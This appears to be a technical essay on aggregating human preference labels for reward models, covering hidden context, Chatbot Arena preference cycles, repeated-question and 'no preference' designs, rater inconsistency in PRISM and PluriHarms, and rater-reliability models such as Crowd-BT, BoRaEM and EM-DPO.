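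Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a standard reward model ranks answers by their average value if the variation from hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, under a mild further condition. In general, though, comparisons don't reveal average value. If half the raters value B at 3 more than A and half at 1 less, B is better by 1 on average. If half value B at 1 more and half at 3 less, A is better by 1 on average. Raters split 50–50 between A and B in both cases. Anonymous labels also don't reveal how much the value gap varies between raters, as *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves for a broad class of methods that includes maximum likelihood.

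Near-copies of an answer also affect the ranking, and language models produce many of them. Suppose the developer adds two near-copies of B to the example, and raters split evenly when comparing B with either copy. B's average win rate falls to 57.5% while A's stays at 60%, so A moves into first place.

Many developers replace the labels on each pair with the majority choice before training. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fit then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many majority contests they win. That puts A first in both three-answer examples, but using majority labels would do harm in the tax example. In World 1, where the majority missed the error, it would turn a 60–40 mistake into a unanimous one, and in World 2 it would erase the considered preference of 40 raters.

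Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They used GPT-3.5 to relabel half the data by the opposite criterion, so that a reward model could not infer the criterion from the prompt. They tested reward models trained on these labels on pairs containing one safe and one harmful answer to a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. The model trained on harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of pairs, the one trained on helpfulness labels in 52.4%, and the one trained on both in 25.1%. Raters who interpret a vague instruction differently could create the same mixture without anyone recording it.

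They also trained reward models to output a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained on helpfulness labels and 77% when it was trained on harmlessness labels, but only 53% when it was trained on both. The drop shows that something is missing from the inputs, but either a difference in values or a misread instruction could have caused it.

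### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran the cycle test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter a prompt, see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The items in this test are the models, not individual answers. After dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, Xing was left with 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

The test statistic is the cyclic share, which is the fraction of the squared log odds that no set of scores can reproduce, with each pair weighted by its number of votes. It is 31% in the three-answer example with small ε, and Xing found 4.2% in the Arena votes. Chance alone produces some cycles, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the fitted Bradley–Terry model. The simulated share averaged 2.5%, and the probability of a share as high as 4.2% was 0.008. This is good evidence that a single score per model does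 not fully describe the decisive votes.

The misfit is small. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or roughly 0.0013 after allowing for sampling noise. For comparison, the outcome of a fair coin toss carries one bit.

The result is also sensitive to ties, which made up 31% of the original votes. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for both models, the p-value rose to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant once rarely compared pairs were also included. Xing suggests that many uninformative labels dilute the signal. This may be right, but users who can't see a hidden difference may well vote for a tie, so dropping ties could remove some of the votes most relevant to a theory of limited attention.

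As Xing acknowledges, the test also does not show that attention causes the cycles. Pooling users or prompts can create them even when everyone understands everything. Suppose half the prompts are about code, where model A scores 2 and models B and C score 0. The other half ask for essays, where A and B score 2 and C scores 0. Each half fits Bradley–Terry perfectly. In the pooled votes, A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, which implies that A should beat C 83% of the time, but A actually beats C 88% of the time. The two figures differ because averaging probabilities is not the same as averaging log odds.

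Arena data combine votes from groups that disagree. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analyzes about 89,000 votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Rankings fitted to a single language or language family separated the models much more sharply than the global ranking or rankings fitted to random groups of votes. Grok-4 was in the global top five but came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages. The data don't identify voters, so nobody can use them to check whether one person's votes form cycles.

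A larger follow-up, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), suggests that similarity between models is a source of misfit. In 1.8 million Arena votes, the log odds between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as Bradley–Terry predicts. For different sizes of one model, the factor was 1.26. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Ties matter here too, since counting them as half wins reduces the factor for versions to 1.19.

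Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against Xing's explanation, because limited attention should make near-copies harder to tell apart. The result does count against the idea that similarity hides differences. But Xing's equation allows a different β for each pair, and seeing two similar answers side by side may make their one difference easy to spot, as with B and C in the tax calculation. Bakshi and colleagues could not separate the effect of similarity within a vote from differences between voters. The effect persisted when they let scores vary across 20 prompt topics, so a crude mixture of topics is an unlikely explanation. Correcting for the effect moved no model more than three places on the leaderboard.

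A reward model scores answers to a given prompt, so it doesn't pool prompts the way a leaderboard does. It still pools raters, whose differences in values and understanding can produce preference cycles on a single prompt.

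## Repeating questions and allowing "no preference"

A developer can undo part of this pooling by showing the same comparison to the same rater twice. If her answers differ, neither a lasting value nor a lasting misreading can fully explain them, since either would push her the same way both times. Saravanan and colleagues proved that persistent disagreement (τ) can be determined from such repeats, and that the share of responses that favour neither answer (α) can be determined by offering a "no preference" option.

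### What a second answer adds

Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. Two labels multiply to +1 if they match and to −1 if they differ, so

P(two labels differ) = (1 − average product) / 2

If the labels come from two different raters, they are independent, and the average product is μ², the square of the mean direction. If both come from one rater whose own mean direction is m, the average product is m², provided that nothing links her two choices except her stable type. Averaged over raters, m² equals μ² + τ, because τ is the variance of m. This gives

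disagreement between raters = (1 − μ²) / 2

disagreement within raters = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

The first minus the second is τ/2.

In the tax example μ is 0.2, so two different raters disagree 48% of the time. If raters who see the comparison twice contradict themselves 10% of the time, the gap between the two rates is 38 percentage points, and τ is twice that, 0.76, out of a possible 0.96. Most of the disagreement would then be stable.

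| | Between raters | Within raters | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| World 1: 60 always miss the error, 40 always see it | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| World 2: 60 prefer decisiveness, 40 prefer accuracy | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |
| World 3: everyone picks A with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0 |

Asking raters the same question twice can identify World 3, where a rater disagrees with herself as often as she disagrees with other raters. It can't separate Worlds 1 and 2, because a rater who consistently misreads a question will repeat her answer, just as a rater with a settled value would.

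A low τ doesn't show that the majority is right, either. Suppose all 100 raters value accuracy, but each misses the error at random 60% of the time and picks A when she misses it. Everyone has the same mean direction, so τ is 0, as in World 3, and averaging more labels would only confirm the mistaken majority for A. Repeating the question would show that the same people sometimes choose B, which is a reason to ask them what changed.

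### What "no preference" adds

Repeats leave α partly open. At least two groups of 100 raters would produce a 60–40 split with 10% self-contradiction:

- Every rater has a preference, 61 for A and 39 for B, and follows it about 95% of the time.
- Fifty raters always favour A, 30 always favour B, and 20 have no preference and toss a coin each time.

τ is 0.76 in both groups, but α is 0 in the first and 0.2 in the second. A "no preference" option tells them apart, because 20 raters in the second group would use it. The option is not enough by itself. If the developer knows only that α and μ are both 0.2, τ can still be anywhere from 0 to 0.76.

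A "no preference" option also keeps habits, such as clicking whichever answer comes first, from distorting the estimate of μ. Without it, the average label is μ + cα, where c is 1 if undecided raters always pick A, −1 if they always pick B and 0 if they toss a fair coin. In the earlier example, 10 raters preferred A, 40 preferred B and 50 had no preference but clicked A, so the average was −0.3 + 0.5 = 0.2. Repeating the comparison in the same order would make the problem worse, because the undecided raters would click A both times and seem to firmly prefer it. If they chose "no preference" instead, the labels would show B's lead of 40 to 10.

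A single "no preference" button covers both "these are equally good" and "I can't compare these". Saravanan and colleagues show that it gives only the combined total, so measuring the share of each takes two buttons. An "I can't judge" button would be especially useful for finding misunderstandings, because a rater who presses it may be admitting that she lacks the knowledge. If raters can also abstain on repeated questions, the developer learns whether the same people keep abstaining and whether they lean towards one answer when they do choose.

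None of this helps with the 60 raters in World 1, who prefer A and believe they have understood both answers, so they have no reason to press either button. The option reveals only the gaps in understanding that a rater knows about. It also depends on honest use, and a rater in a hurry may press it to avoid reading two long answers.

### Memory between repeats

The formula for τ fails if a rater remembers her first answer and repeats it. Suppose a share c of the raters in World 3 do this while the rest choose afresh. Disagreement within raters falls from 48% to 48% × (1 − c). If c is 79%, disagreement falls to 10%, and the developer calculates a τ of 0.76 when the true value is 0.

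The opposite error is also possible. If a rater looks up the tax rule between the two occasions, her answers will differ, and a previously stable misreading will look like a slip.

Temporary conditions can also make a rater's two answers correlated. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress or distressing work may shift what raters reward, and that raters who share working conditions may shift together. They also propose a plan for testing this. If they are right, a rater who answers twice under the same strain would seem to have a stable preference. A strain that affects every rater would shift μ itself, and comparing raters would not detect it.

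Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and using separate sessions where possible. They suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. For important datasets, they suggest repeating 20–30% of items after one or two weeks. After a longer gap, raters are less likely to remember their first answers, but they have had more time to learn something or change their minds.

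### Denoise, personalize or query

Saravanan and colleagues turn the two measurements into a rule for each comparison. The developer sets a threshold for α and another for τ, and then:

1. If α is above its threshold, query: ask for richer feedback, or abstain from drawing a conclusion.
2. Otherwise, if τ is above its threshold, personalize.
3. Otherwise, denoise.

They put α first as a precaution, because a developer who finds that many raters have no preference should learn more before treating the disagreement as noise or as a difference to preserve.

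τ is 0.96 in both World 1 and World 2, so the rule gives "personalize" for both. That suits World 2 but would preserve a mistake in World 1. A high τ is better treated as a reason to find out why raters differ.

The amount of data needed depends on the margin Γ (gamma), the smallest distance between a true value of τ or α and its threshold. It also depends on the number of comparisons Q and the accepted risk δ (delta) of choosing a wrong action for any of them. Saravanan and colleagues prove that these amounts per comparison are enough:

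| Data | Sufficient amount | With Γ = 0.1, Q = 1, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous labels | 128 × ln(6Q/δ) / Γ² | about 61,300 |
| Repeat pairs | 32 × ln(6Q/δ) / Γ² | about 15,300 |
| Responses with a "no preference" option | 2 × ln(6Q/δ) / Γ² | about 960 |

The bound of 15,300 repeat pairs is impractical for one tax question, but the task usually requires far fewer. The proof limits the error in the repeat data to a quarter of the margin, which multiplies the number of pairs by 16, and it uses a worst-case inequality. If μ is already well known, a normal approximation suggests that about 270 pairs would keep the risk of putting τ on the wrong side of its threshold below 5%.

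The simulations used even fewer repeat pairs. Saravanan and colleagues created 360 comparisons, a third of them suited to each of the three actions, with 512 anonymous labels per comparison. They added between 2 and 64 repeat pairs and the same number of responses with a "no preference" option. The bound would have required about 20,200 repeat pairs per comparison. Repeats alone identified the comparisons to personalize but missed those to query, while the "no preference" option alone identified those to query but missed those to personalize. Only the combination reliably recovered all three actions.

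The bound guarantees that all 360 actions are right at once, while the simulations measure the average share that are right. Even with 64 pairs, the estimate of τ has a standard error of about 0.12, so a comparison with a true τ of 0.02 would cross the simulations' threshold of 0.15 roughly 15% of the time. The simulated comparisons were also fairly easy, since none lay close to a threshold and no simulated rater had a memory.

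Even datasets with several raters per comparison, such as MultiPref (four) and HelpSteer2 (three to five), fall far short of 64 repeat pairs, so a developer would have to pool similar comparisons. The formula allows this because the average gap between the two disagreement rates is half the average τ. With one repeat on each of 1,000 comparisons, the standard error of the within-rater rate is at most 1.6 percentage points.

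Pooling has to combine disagreement rates, not raw labels. Suppose all raters pick A in the same half of the comparisons and B in the other half. They never disagree, but the pooled labels have a μ of 0 and perfect self-agreement, so the formula would give a τ of 1. Squaring the observed average also biases τ when there are few raters. With four raters and a true μ of 0.2, τ is too low by 0.24 on average. Counting disagreements between distinct raters avoids this bias.

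An average τ can also hide differences between questions. A τ of 0.4 across tax questions might mean moderate disagreement on all of them, or a τ of 0.8 on half and 0 on the rest. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates variation due to the item, the individual annotator and particular pairs of annotators. In its case study, ambiguous items alone did not account for most of the disagreement. Annotators had stable tendencies, and certain pairs consistently agreed or diverged. These findings support pooling across items, although a stable tendency could still come from consistently misreading the questions.

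*Separating Value Disagreement from Data Uncertainty in Pluralistic Preference Data* describes a model that estimates the average and spread of preferences separately, and proposes a rule for choosing between "collect more annotators" and "preserve disagreement". Results from a preliminary simulation with held-out annotators were in the predicted direction. The rule addresses a shortage of labels, which the thresholds for τ and α do not check for. But adding annotators who miss the same tax error would only strengthen the apparent case for preserving the disagreement in World 1.

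### Inconsistent raters in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for self-contradiction in two existing datasets. They argue that developers should check whether responses reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. A response may be a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no opinion but wants to be cooperative. The political scientist Philip Converse described non-attitudes in 1964, after finding that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. A response may also be a constructed preference, which a person forms on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently depending on whether a treatment is described as having a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate".

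*PRISM-X* (2026) describes PRISM's rating scale as a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", with a hidden score from 1 to 100. *PluriHarms* (2026) contains 150 prompts, each with 100 ratings of how harmful it is. Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model's numerical representations of the prompts to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

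They then narrowed the PRISM pairs to 44 cases in which one person had given different scores to the same reply, from the same model, to the same prompt. The scores differed by 35 points on average. They sorted the cases by hand:

| Type | Cases | Example | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude or give less weight |
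| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only echoed the user scored 91 and 50 | Fix the procedure or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

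PluriHarms has no exact repeats, so the analysis used seven pairs of similar prompts. Three pairs were judged equivalent, but 16.7% of the paired ratings on them differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt should have been worse, but 7.9% of the paired ratings reversed the expected order by more than 15 points.

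Ghafouri and colleagues computed an inconsistency ratio for each PluriHarms rater to see whether inconsistency affects the overall verdict. The ratio compares how much a rater's scores vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random selections of her ratings. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than those above it. The researchers also report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts in simulations that drew five raters at a time.

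### How much the inconsistency figures show

The 44 exact repeats are the best evidence that some raters have no stable answer. They do not show how common this is, because Ghafouri and colleagues examined only cases that had failed the 15-point test. The sorting is also partly circular. The researchers classified all 18 generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them.

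PRISM was also not designed for retests. Four models answered each opening prompt, and the highest-rated one then supplied two replies at every later turn (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). A rater might therefore have scored the same greeting against different alternatives, and it may deserve a lower score next to a warmer one.

These are ratings, while reward models are usually trained on choices. Someone who scores a reply 87 one day and 54 the next may still prefer it to the alternative both times. A slider without numbers is also difficult to set precisely, although it probably makes the earlier score harder to remember.

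The broader rates are weaker evidence. Four of the seven PluriHarms pairs differ in ways that should change the score, so the 36% inconsistency rate includes some sensible distinctions. On the three equivalent pairs, 29% of paired ratings differed by more than 15 points. It is debatable whether the reactor prompts are equivalent, since the group's average rating fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings. A person who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could also misjudge one of them, which would be a misunderstanding rather than a constructed preference.

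For PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the typical rater was inconsistent on 56% of similar pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the overall 20%, but it is close to the 55% they found in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs. That pool seems to match prompts without requiring similar replies. If so, the 55% includes cases where a rater gave different scores to different answers to the same question, which is what the ratings were meant to capture.

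The 13-point difference and the reversed verdicts depend on the inconsistency ratio, which does not involve repeated questions. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and severe prompts. A rater who gives 5 to a question about protecting children online and 95 to one about deceiving them therefore has a higher variance within the theme than a rater who gives both 90. The ratio may thus score people who judge each request on its details as less consistent than those who condemn a whole topic, which would also help explain why "consistent" raters are stricter.

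The 18.6% figure appears to combine the results of two filters. Keeping only the low-inconsistency raters reversed the verdicts on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and keeping only the high-inconsistency raters reversed 11, for a total of 28 (18.7%). PluriHarms favoured prompts likely to divide people, so its verdicts probably flip more often than verdicts in ordinary data would.

Filtering could therefore remove a viewpoint along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted the ratio, so the filter probably wouldn't remove an identifiable social group. But the ratio's correlation with average harm scores was −0.65, so the filter would remove many permissive raters, and nobody has shown that those raters are wrong.

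Ghafouri and colleagues reject the suggestion that raters were merely inattentive, because the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks and varied with content and wording. They agree that a random-utility model can correctly describe a constructed preference, since a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference for it. But they object to using the model for someone who has no preference or whose choice follows the wording of the question. They also accept that richer noise models could fit the data, but argue that one noise term would hide problems that need different remedies. These replies support testing raters for consistency more than they support this particular filter, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

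### When raters read "helpful" differently

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend using differential item functioning to detect raters who consistently apply different readings of "helpful". Test designers use this method to compare people from two groups who have the same level of the trait that a test measures. If the two groups still answer a question differently, that question is also measuring something else.

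For preference data, a developer could first ask raters which of two answers is more factually informative, over many comparisons, and use the results to estimate how each rater judges informativeness (θ, theta). The developer would then ask which answer is more helpful and fit

log odds of choosing A = a + bθ + cG

where G is 1 for raters in one group and 0 for raters in the other. If c is zero, raters with the same θ respond alike whatever their group. Suppose A is informative but blunt and B is warm but vague. Among raters with the same θ, 80% of one group choose A and 40% of the other do. The log odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so c is about −1.8 for the second group, and "helpful" does not work the same way for both. A further term, the product of θ and G, would show whether the difference depends on θ.

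The check needs several comparisons for each criterion, a record of who the raters are, and some questions that both groups interpret the same way. If one group misread every question in the same direction, the error would enter θ and c could be zero, so the check could miss it. It would also miss an unusual reading that is equally common in both groups.

A nonzero c may mean that the second group missed a guideline defining "helpful" as informative, or that they understood it and chose warmth anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpreted the criteria and replacing broad words with specific ones such as "accurate" and "complete".

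## Estimating each rater's reliability across many comparisons

Interviews and repeated questions take time that raters could spend on new comparisons. A developer who records who gave each label can also learn about the raters from ordinary comparisons, by checking each person's choices against everyone else's. A rater who agrees with the others on 95 of 100 clear-cut comparisons is probably reading carefully, while one who agrees on 50 may be clicking at random. Several models use this idea to score each rater's reliability, but they must assume that raters have something in common.

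### One set of scores for everyone

Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that all raters respond to the same scores. Bugakova, Fedorova and colleagues (2019) give its formula in *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases*:

P(rater k picks A) = ρ_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − ρ_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the Bradley–Terry curve, and ρ_k (rho) is the probability that the rater follows the shared scores instead of their reverse. When ρ_k = 1, the formula is ordinary Bradley–Terry. When ρ_k = 0.5, the rater chooses at random, and when ρ_k = 0, she follows the reversed scores.

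Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, use a multiplier instead:

P(rater s picks w over l) = σ(β_s(r_w − r_l))

The reliability β_s runs from −1 to 1. A rater with β_s = 1 is called perfect, one with β_s = 0 a spammer, and one with β_s = −1 adversarial. The equation is the same as Xing's, except that it has no defaults, uses one β per rater instead of one per comparison, and allows β to be negative.

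The two formulas give different error rates when one answer scores much higher than the other. A Crowd-BT rater with ρ = 0.9 picks the lower-scored answer at least 10% of the time, however large the gap, which fits misclicks. With the multiplier, the error rate falls toward zero as the gap grows, which fits weak attention. A rater with β = 0.5 picks the higher-scored answer 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 10.

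Sharing one set of scores gives the data a simple structure. Suppose A scores 3, B scores 2 and C scores 0. Three raters would then have these log odds:

| Rater | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| β = −1 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Every row is a multiple of every other row, so the table has rank one. Comparing two raters on the same pair gives the ratio of their reliabilities, and comparing two pairs for the same rater gives the ratio of the gaps. With 100 raters and 3 answers, there are 200 independent log odds but only 101 unknowns, so the data can also show that the model is wrong. A single comparison by a single rater doesn't give more log odds than unknowns, which is why any scores could fit it.

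The scale is still arbitrary, because smaller reliabilities can offset larger scores. Reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the table unchanged, so the labels don't show whether the first two raters are reliable and the third adversarial, or the other way round. Someone has to decide which group to trust, and in practice they usually choose the majority.

### How BoRaEM finds scores and reliabilities together

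Shejole and colleagues' algorithm, BoRaEM, uses expectation–maximization (EM), a method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and refitting the model. It works as follows:

1. Set every score to 0 and every β to 0.8.
2. For each label, calculate the current log odds L = β_s(r_w − r_l), where w is the chosen answer and l the other one. Then calculate a weight v = tanh(L/2)/(2L), or 1/4 if L is 0. These weights replace the logistic curve with a quadratic one that is easy to maximize.
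3. Hold the reliabilities fixed and solve a set of linear equations for the scores. A label from a rater with a positive β pushes the chosen answer up and the other down. A label from a rater with a negative β does the reverse.
4. Hold the scores fixed and update each rater's reliability to β_s = Σd / (2Σvd²), where d = r_w − r_l and the sums run over her labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they settle, rescale the scores to a standard size, adjust the reliabilities to match, and return to step 2. Stop when the fit barely improves.

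The published pseudocode puts step 4 before step 3, but a rater's choices can't be measured against the scores while all the scores are zero. The full version adds mild penalties that keep β close to zero for raters with few labels.

Shejole and colleagues prove that the fit improves with every round and that, under certain conditions, each round gets close to the best solution available to it. Those conditions are far from realistic. The proof assumes scores between −0.1 and 0.1, so even a perfect rater would pick the better item at most 55% of the time. It also requires a number of comparisons proportional to the number of raters times the number of items. That product is 37 million in their larger dataset, which has only 250,249 comparisons.

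That dataset, FaceAge, asked 4,091 raters which of two people looked older, using 9,150 photographs of people whose ages were known. The smaller one asked 624 raters which of two passages was harder to read. Accuracy here is the percentage of pairs that each method put in the right order:

| Method | FaceAge | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 79.01 | 68.04 |
| BARP | 79.08 | 68.19 |
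| Factor-BT | 79.16 | 69.47 |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17 | 70.02 |
| BoRaEM | 79.21 | 69.59 |

Estimating reliability adds only 0.2 points on FaceAge, partly because the dataset's creators had already removed raters who failed test questions. BoRaEM's clearest advantage over Crowd-BT on this dataset is speed, since it takes 6.6 seconds and Crowd-BT takes 138. Estimating reliability helps more when many raters are unreliable. Shejole and colleagues added simulated raters who clicked at random, always chose the same side or deliberately reversed their answers, until these made up 44% of the pool. The performance of BoRaEM and two closely related methods declined least, while that of Bradley–Terry and BARP declined substantially.

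In simulations where no rater was adversarial and labels were scarce, plain Bradley–Terry did better than the model that also estimated reliability, because it had fewer quantities to estimate. In another simulation, reliabilities were spread evenly between −1 and 1, so about half the raters preferred the worse item. BoRaEM still did well, but something outside the model must have determined the sign of the reliabilities, because the labels alone could not identify which half of the raters preferred the better item.

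Ages are facts, and the reading passages had standard difficulty levels. A rater who consistently gets the order wrong in these tasks is mistaken, so it makes sense to call her unreliable. Neither dataset shows what happens when raters want different things.

### Models that name the bias

A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer is predictable, but Crowd-BT gives her a ρ near 0.5, so her labels contribute nothing to the estimated scores. Bugakova and colleagues designed Factor-BT to use such labels. In this model, each rater has her own probability of following the shared scores. Otherwise, she responds to listed features of the comparison that should be irrelevant, such as position or background design, and the model estimates how strongly each feature attracts her.

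They tested it by having 194 raters on a platform owned by the search company Yandex compare Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth. Google should have won, though some raters could recognize Yandex's design. When the researchers added simulated raters who always chose the left side, only Factor-BT and plain Bradley–Terry kept Google ahead throughout. In a second test that mixed left-biased and Yandex-biased raters, Crowd-BT was more stable than Factor-BT. On the reading data, Bugakova and colleagues found Factor-BT the most accurate even without added spammers, while Shejole and colleagues ranked Crowd-BT above it.

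BARP, a 2024 model by Ferrara and colleagues, adds each rater's bias for or against a known group of items directly to the log odds:

log odds of A over B = (r_A − r_B) + θ_s(g_A − g_B)

Here g is 1 if the item belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and θ_s is the rater's bias. This restricts Xing's default to one number per rater, multiplied by a known feature, which leaves enough data to estimate that number.

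The restriction works only if the feature is irrelevant to value. Position on the screen is a safe choice, but confident tone is not. The 60 raters who chose the confident tax answer would get a large θ whether they had missed its error (World 1) or wanted a decisive answer (World 2), so listing tone as a bias assumes World 1 before looking at the data.

### A careful minority with a negative reliability

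Suppose 100 raters each judge 50 comparisons between a confident, flawed answer and a cautious, correct one, as in the tax example. Sixty raters choose the confident answer 45 times out of 50, and the other 40 choose it 5 times out of 50. Overall, the confident answer wins 58% of the time, so a standard Bradley–Terry fit gives it a small lead of 0.32.

BoRaEM starts with every β at 0.8. This simplified example gives every pair the same gap and leaves out the penalties. Step 3 then scores the confident answers 0.4 higher. In step 4, a rater from the group of 40 has chosen the lower-scoring answer 45 times and the higher-scoring one 5 times, so her Σd is −40 × 0.4 = −16. The denominator is 2 × 50 × 0.25 × 0.4² = 4, so her β is −16 / 4 = −4. Each rater in the group of 60 gets a β of +4. After further rounds and rescaling to a β of ±1, the confident answers score 2.2 higher, which is the log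 odds of a 90% preference.

The fit has counted every vote by the 40 for a cautious answer as a vote for the confident one. A nearly even split has become a strong verdict, and the dissenters have added to it. Both of these worlds give the same labels and the same result:

| | 60 raters with β = 1 | 40 raters with β = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Miss the errors | See the errors and reject them |
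| World 2 | See the errors but prefer decisiveness | See the errors and prefer accuracy |

In World 1, the raters labeled "adversarial" are the only ones who understood the answers, while in World 2 they are careful people who hold a minority view. Crowd-BT likewise gives the 40 a ρ below 0.5.

Ruling out negative reliabilities gives the 40 raters β = 0, so the fit ignores their votes instead of reversing them, but the confident answers still lead by 2.2. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes this kind of down-weighting as a strength of models that estimate each rater's precision, which is true when low precision means carelessness.

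Exact opposites are probably rare among real raters. A more common problem may be a rater whose values are unrelated to the majority's, such as one who judges answers by warmth while most judge by accuracy. She will pick the majority's favourite about half the time, so her Σd will be near zero and the model will treat her as a random clicker. Repeating a few questions would expose the mistake, because her answers would be more consistent than a random clicker's.

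### The chance that a label is wrong

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collective Preference Optimization*, apply Crowd-BT's idea to individual labels. Their method works with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model, and with similar methods. If p is the current model's probability that the chosen answer is the better one, and ρ is the rater's reliability, the probability that the label is correct is

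pρ / (pρ + (1 − p)(1 − ρ))

Suppose a rater's reliability ρ is 0.9. If the model gives the chosen answer a 10% chance of being better, the label has a 50% chance of being correct. If the model gives it a 1% chance, the label's chance of being correct falls to 8%, and training then pushes the model mainly towards the answer the rater rejected. Each rater's reliability becomes the average of these probabilities over her labels, and the two steps repeat.

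The paper's first assumption is that a single "latent collective preference" lies behind the labels. A label is wrong if it goes against that preference. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that people legitimately disagree, but say that for an algorithm seeking one unified preference, such disagreement is "functionally equivalent to noise". By this definition, the 40 raters in World 2 give mostly wrong labels, however well they understand the answers. In World 1, fully informed raters would collectively prefer the cautious answers, but the algorithm cannot observe that preference and would tend to follow the 60 raters.

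They prove that the estimated reliability converges to the true reliability if the model's probabilities already match the collective preference. This condition is demanding because the method is meant to learn that preference. In a test, they flipped known fractions of labels at random, and the estimates closely tracked a reference based on GPT-4o's judgements. Random flips are transient errors, so the test doesn't cover repeated misreadings or differences in values.

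The method also improved finished models. For Mistral 7B trained with DPO, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. For Llama 3 8B, the win rate rose from 23.4% to 28.8% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. These gains suggest that trusting unusual labels less can make training more effective, but they don't show that those labels were mistakes.

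These experiments also didn't compare raters, because the datasets didn't identify them. Cao and colleagues instead treated all labels as coming from one virtual annotator. We can't infer that annotator's reliability from a split between two answers, because a larger gap can again offset a lower ρ. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) interprets a similar fitted scale more cautiously. It doesn't assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also reflect unclear tasks or legitimate differences in preference.

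### Allowing several reward functions

An obvious remedy is to let groups of raters have their own scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) does this with an algorithm called EM-DPO. The developer chooses the number of rater types, and the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first calculates how probable each rater's labels are under each type's model, which gives the probability that she belongs to that type. It then retrains each type's model, weighting each rater's labels by the probability that she belongs to that type.

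In the worked case, one type would choose confident answers 90% of the time and the other 10%. If the types are equally common, three confident choices in a row make the odds 729 to 1 that a rater belongs to the first type. The 40 now have their own reward function, so the model can fit every rater without a negative β.

But this account predicts exactly the same labels as the one with a single reward and 40 adversaries, because reversing a rater's β has the same effect as reversing her scores, so we can't use the labels to justify the more charitable reading. When groups agree on some topics and disagree on others, the table of log odds no longer has rank one, and we can tell from the labels that one set of scores is not enough. Even then, the second type may consist of people with different values or people who misread one kind of question. In World 1, EM-DPO would produce a language model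 tailored to raters who miss tax errors.

The number of types also determines how much error the model can detect. A model with one type treats every lasting departure from the shared scores as unreliability, while a model with as many types as raters treats them all as preferences, including those caused by a consistent misreading.

Each type also needs its own model and enough labels to train it. EM can settle on a poor solution depending on where it starts, and real preferences probably vary continuously instead of falling into types. A developer who wants one system for everyone must also decide how to combine the models. Chidambaram and colleagues combine them to minimize the largest loss for any type, compared with using that type's own model.

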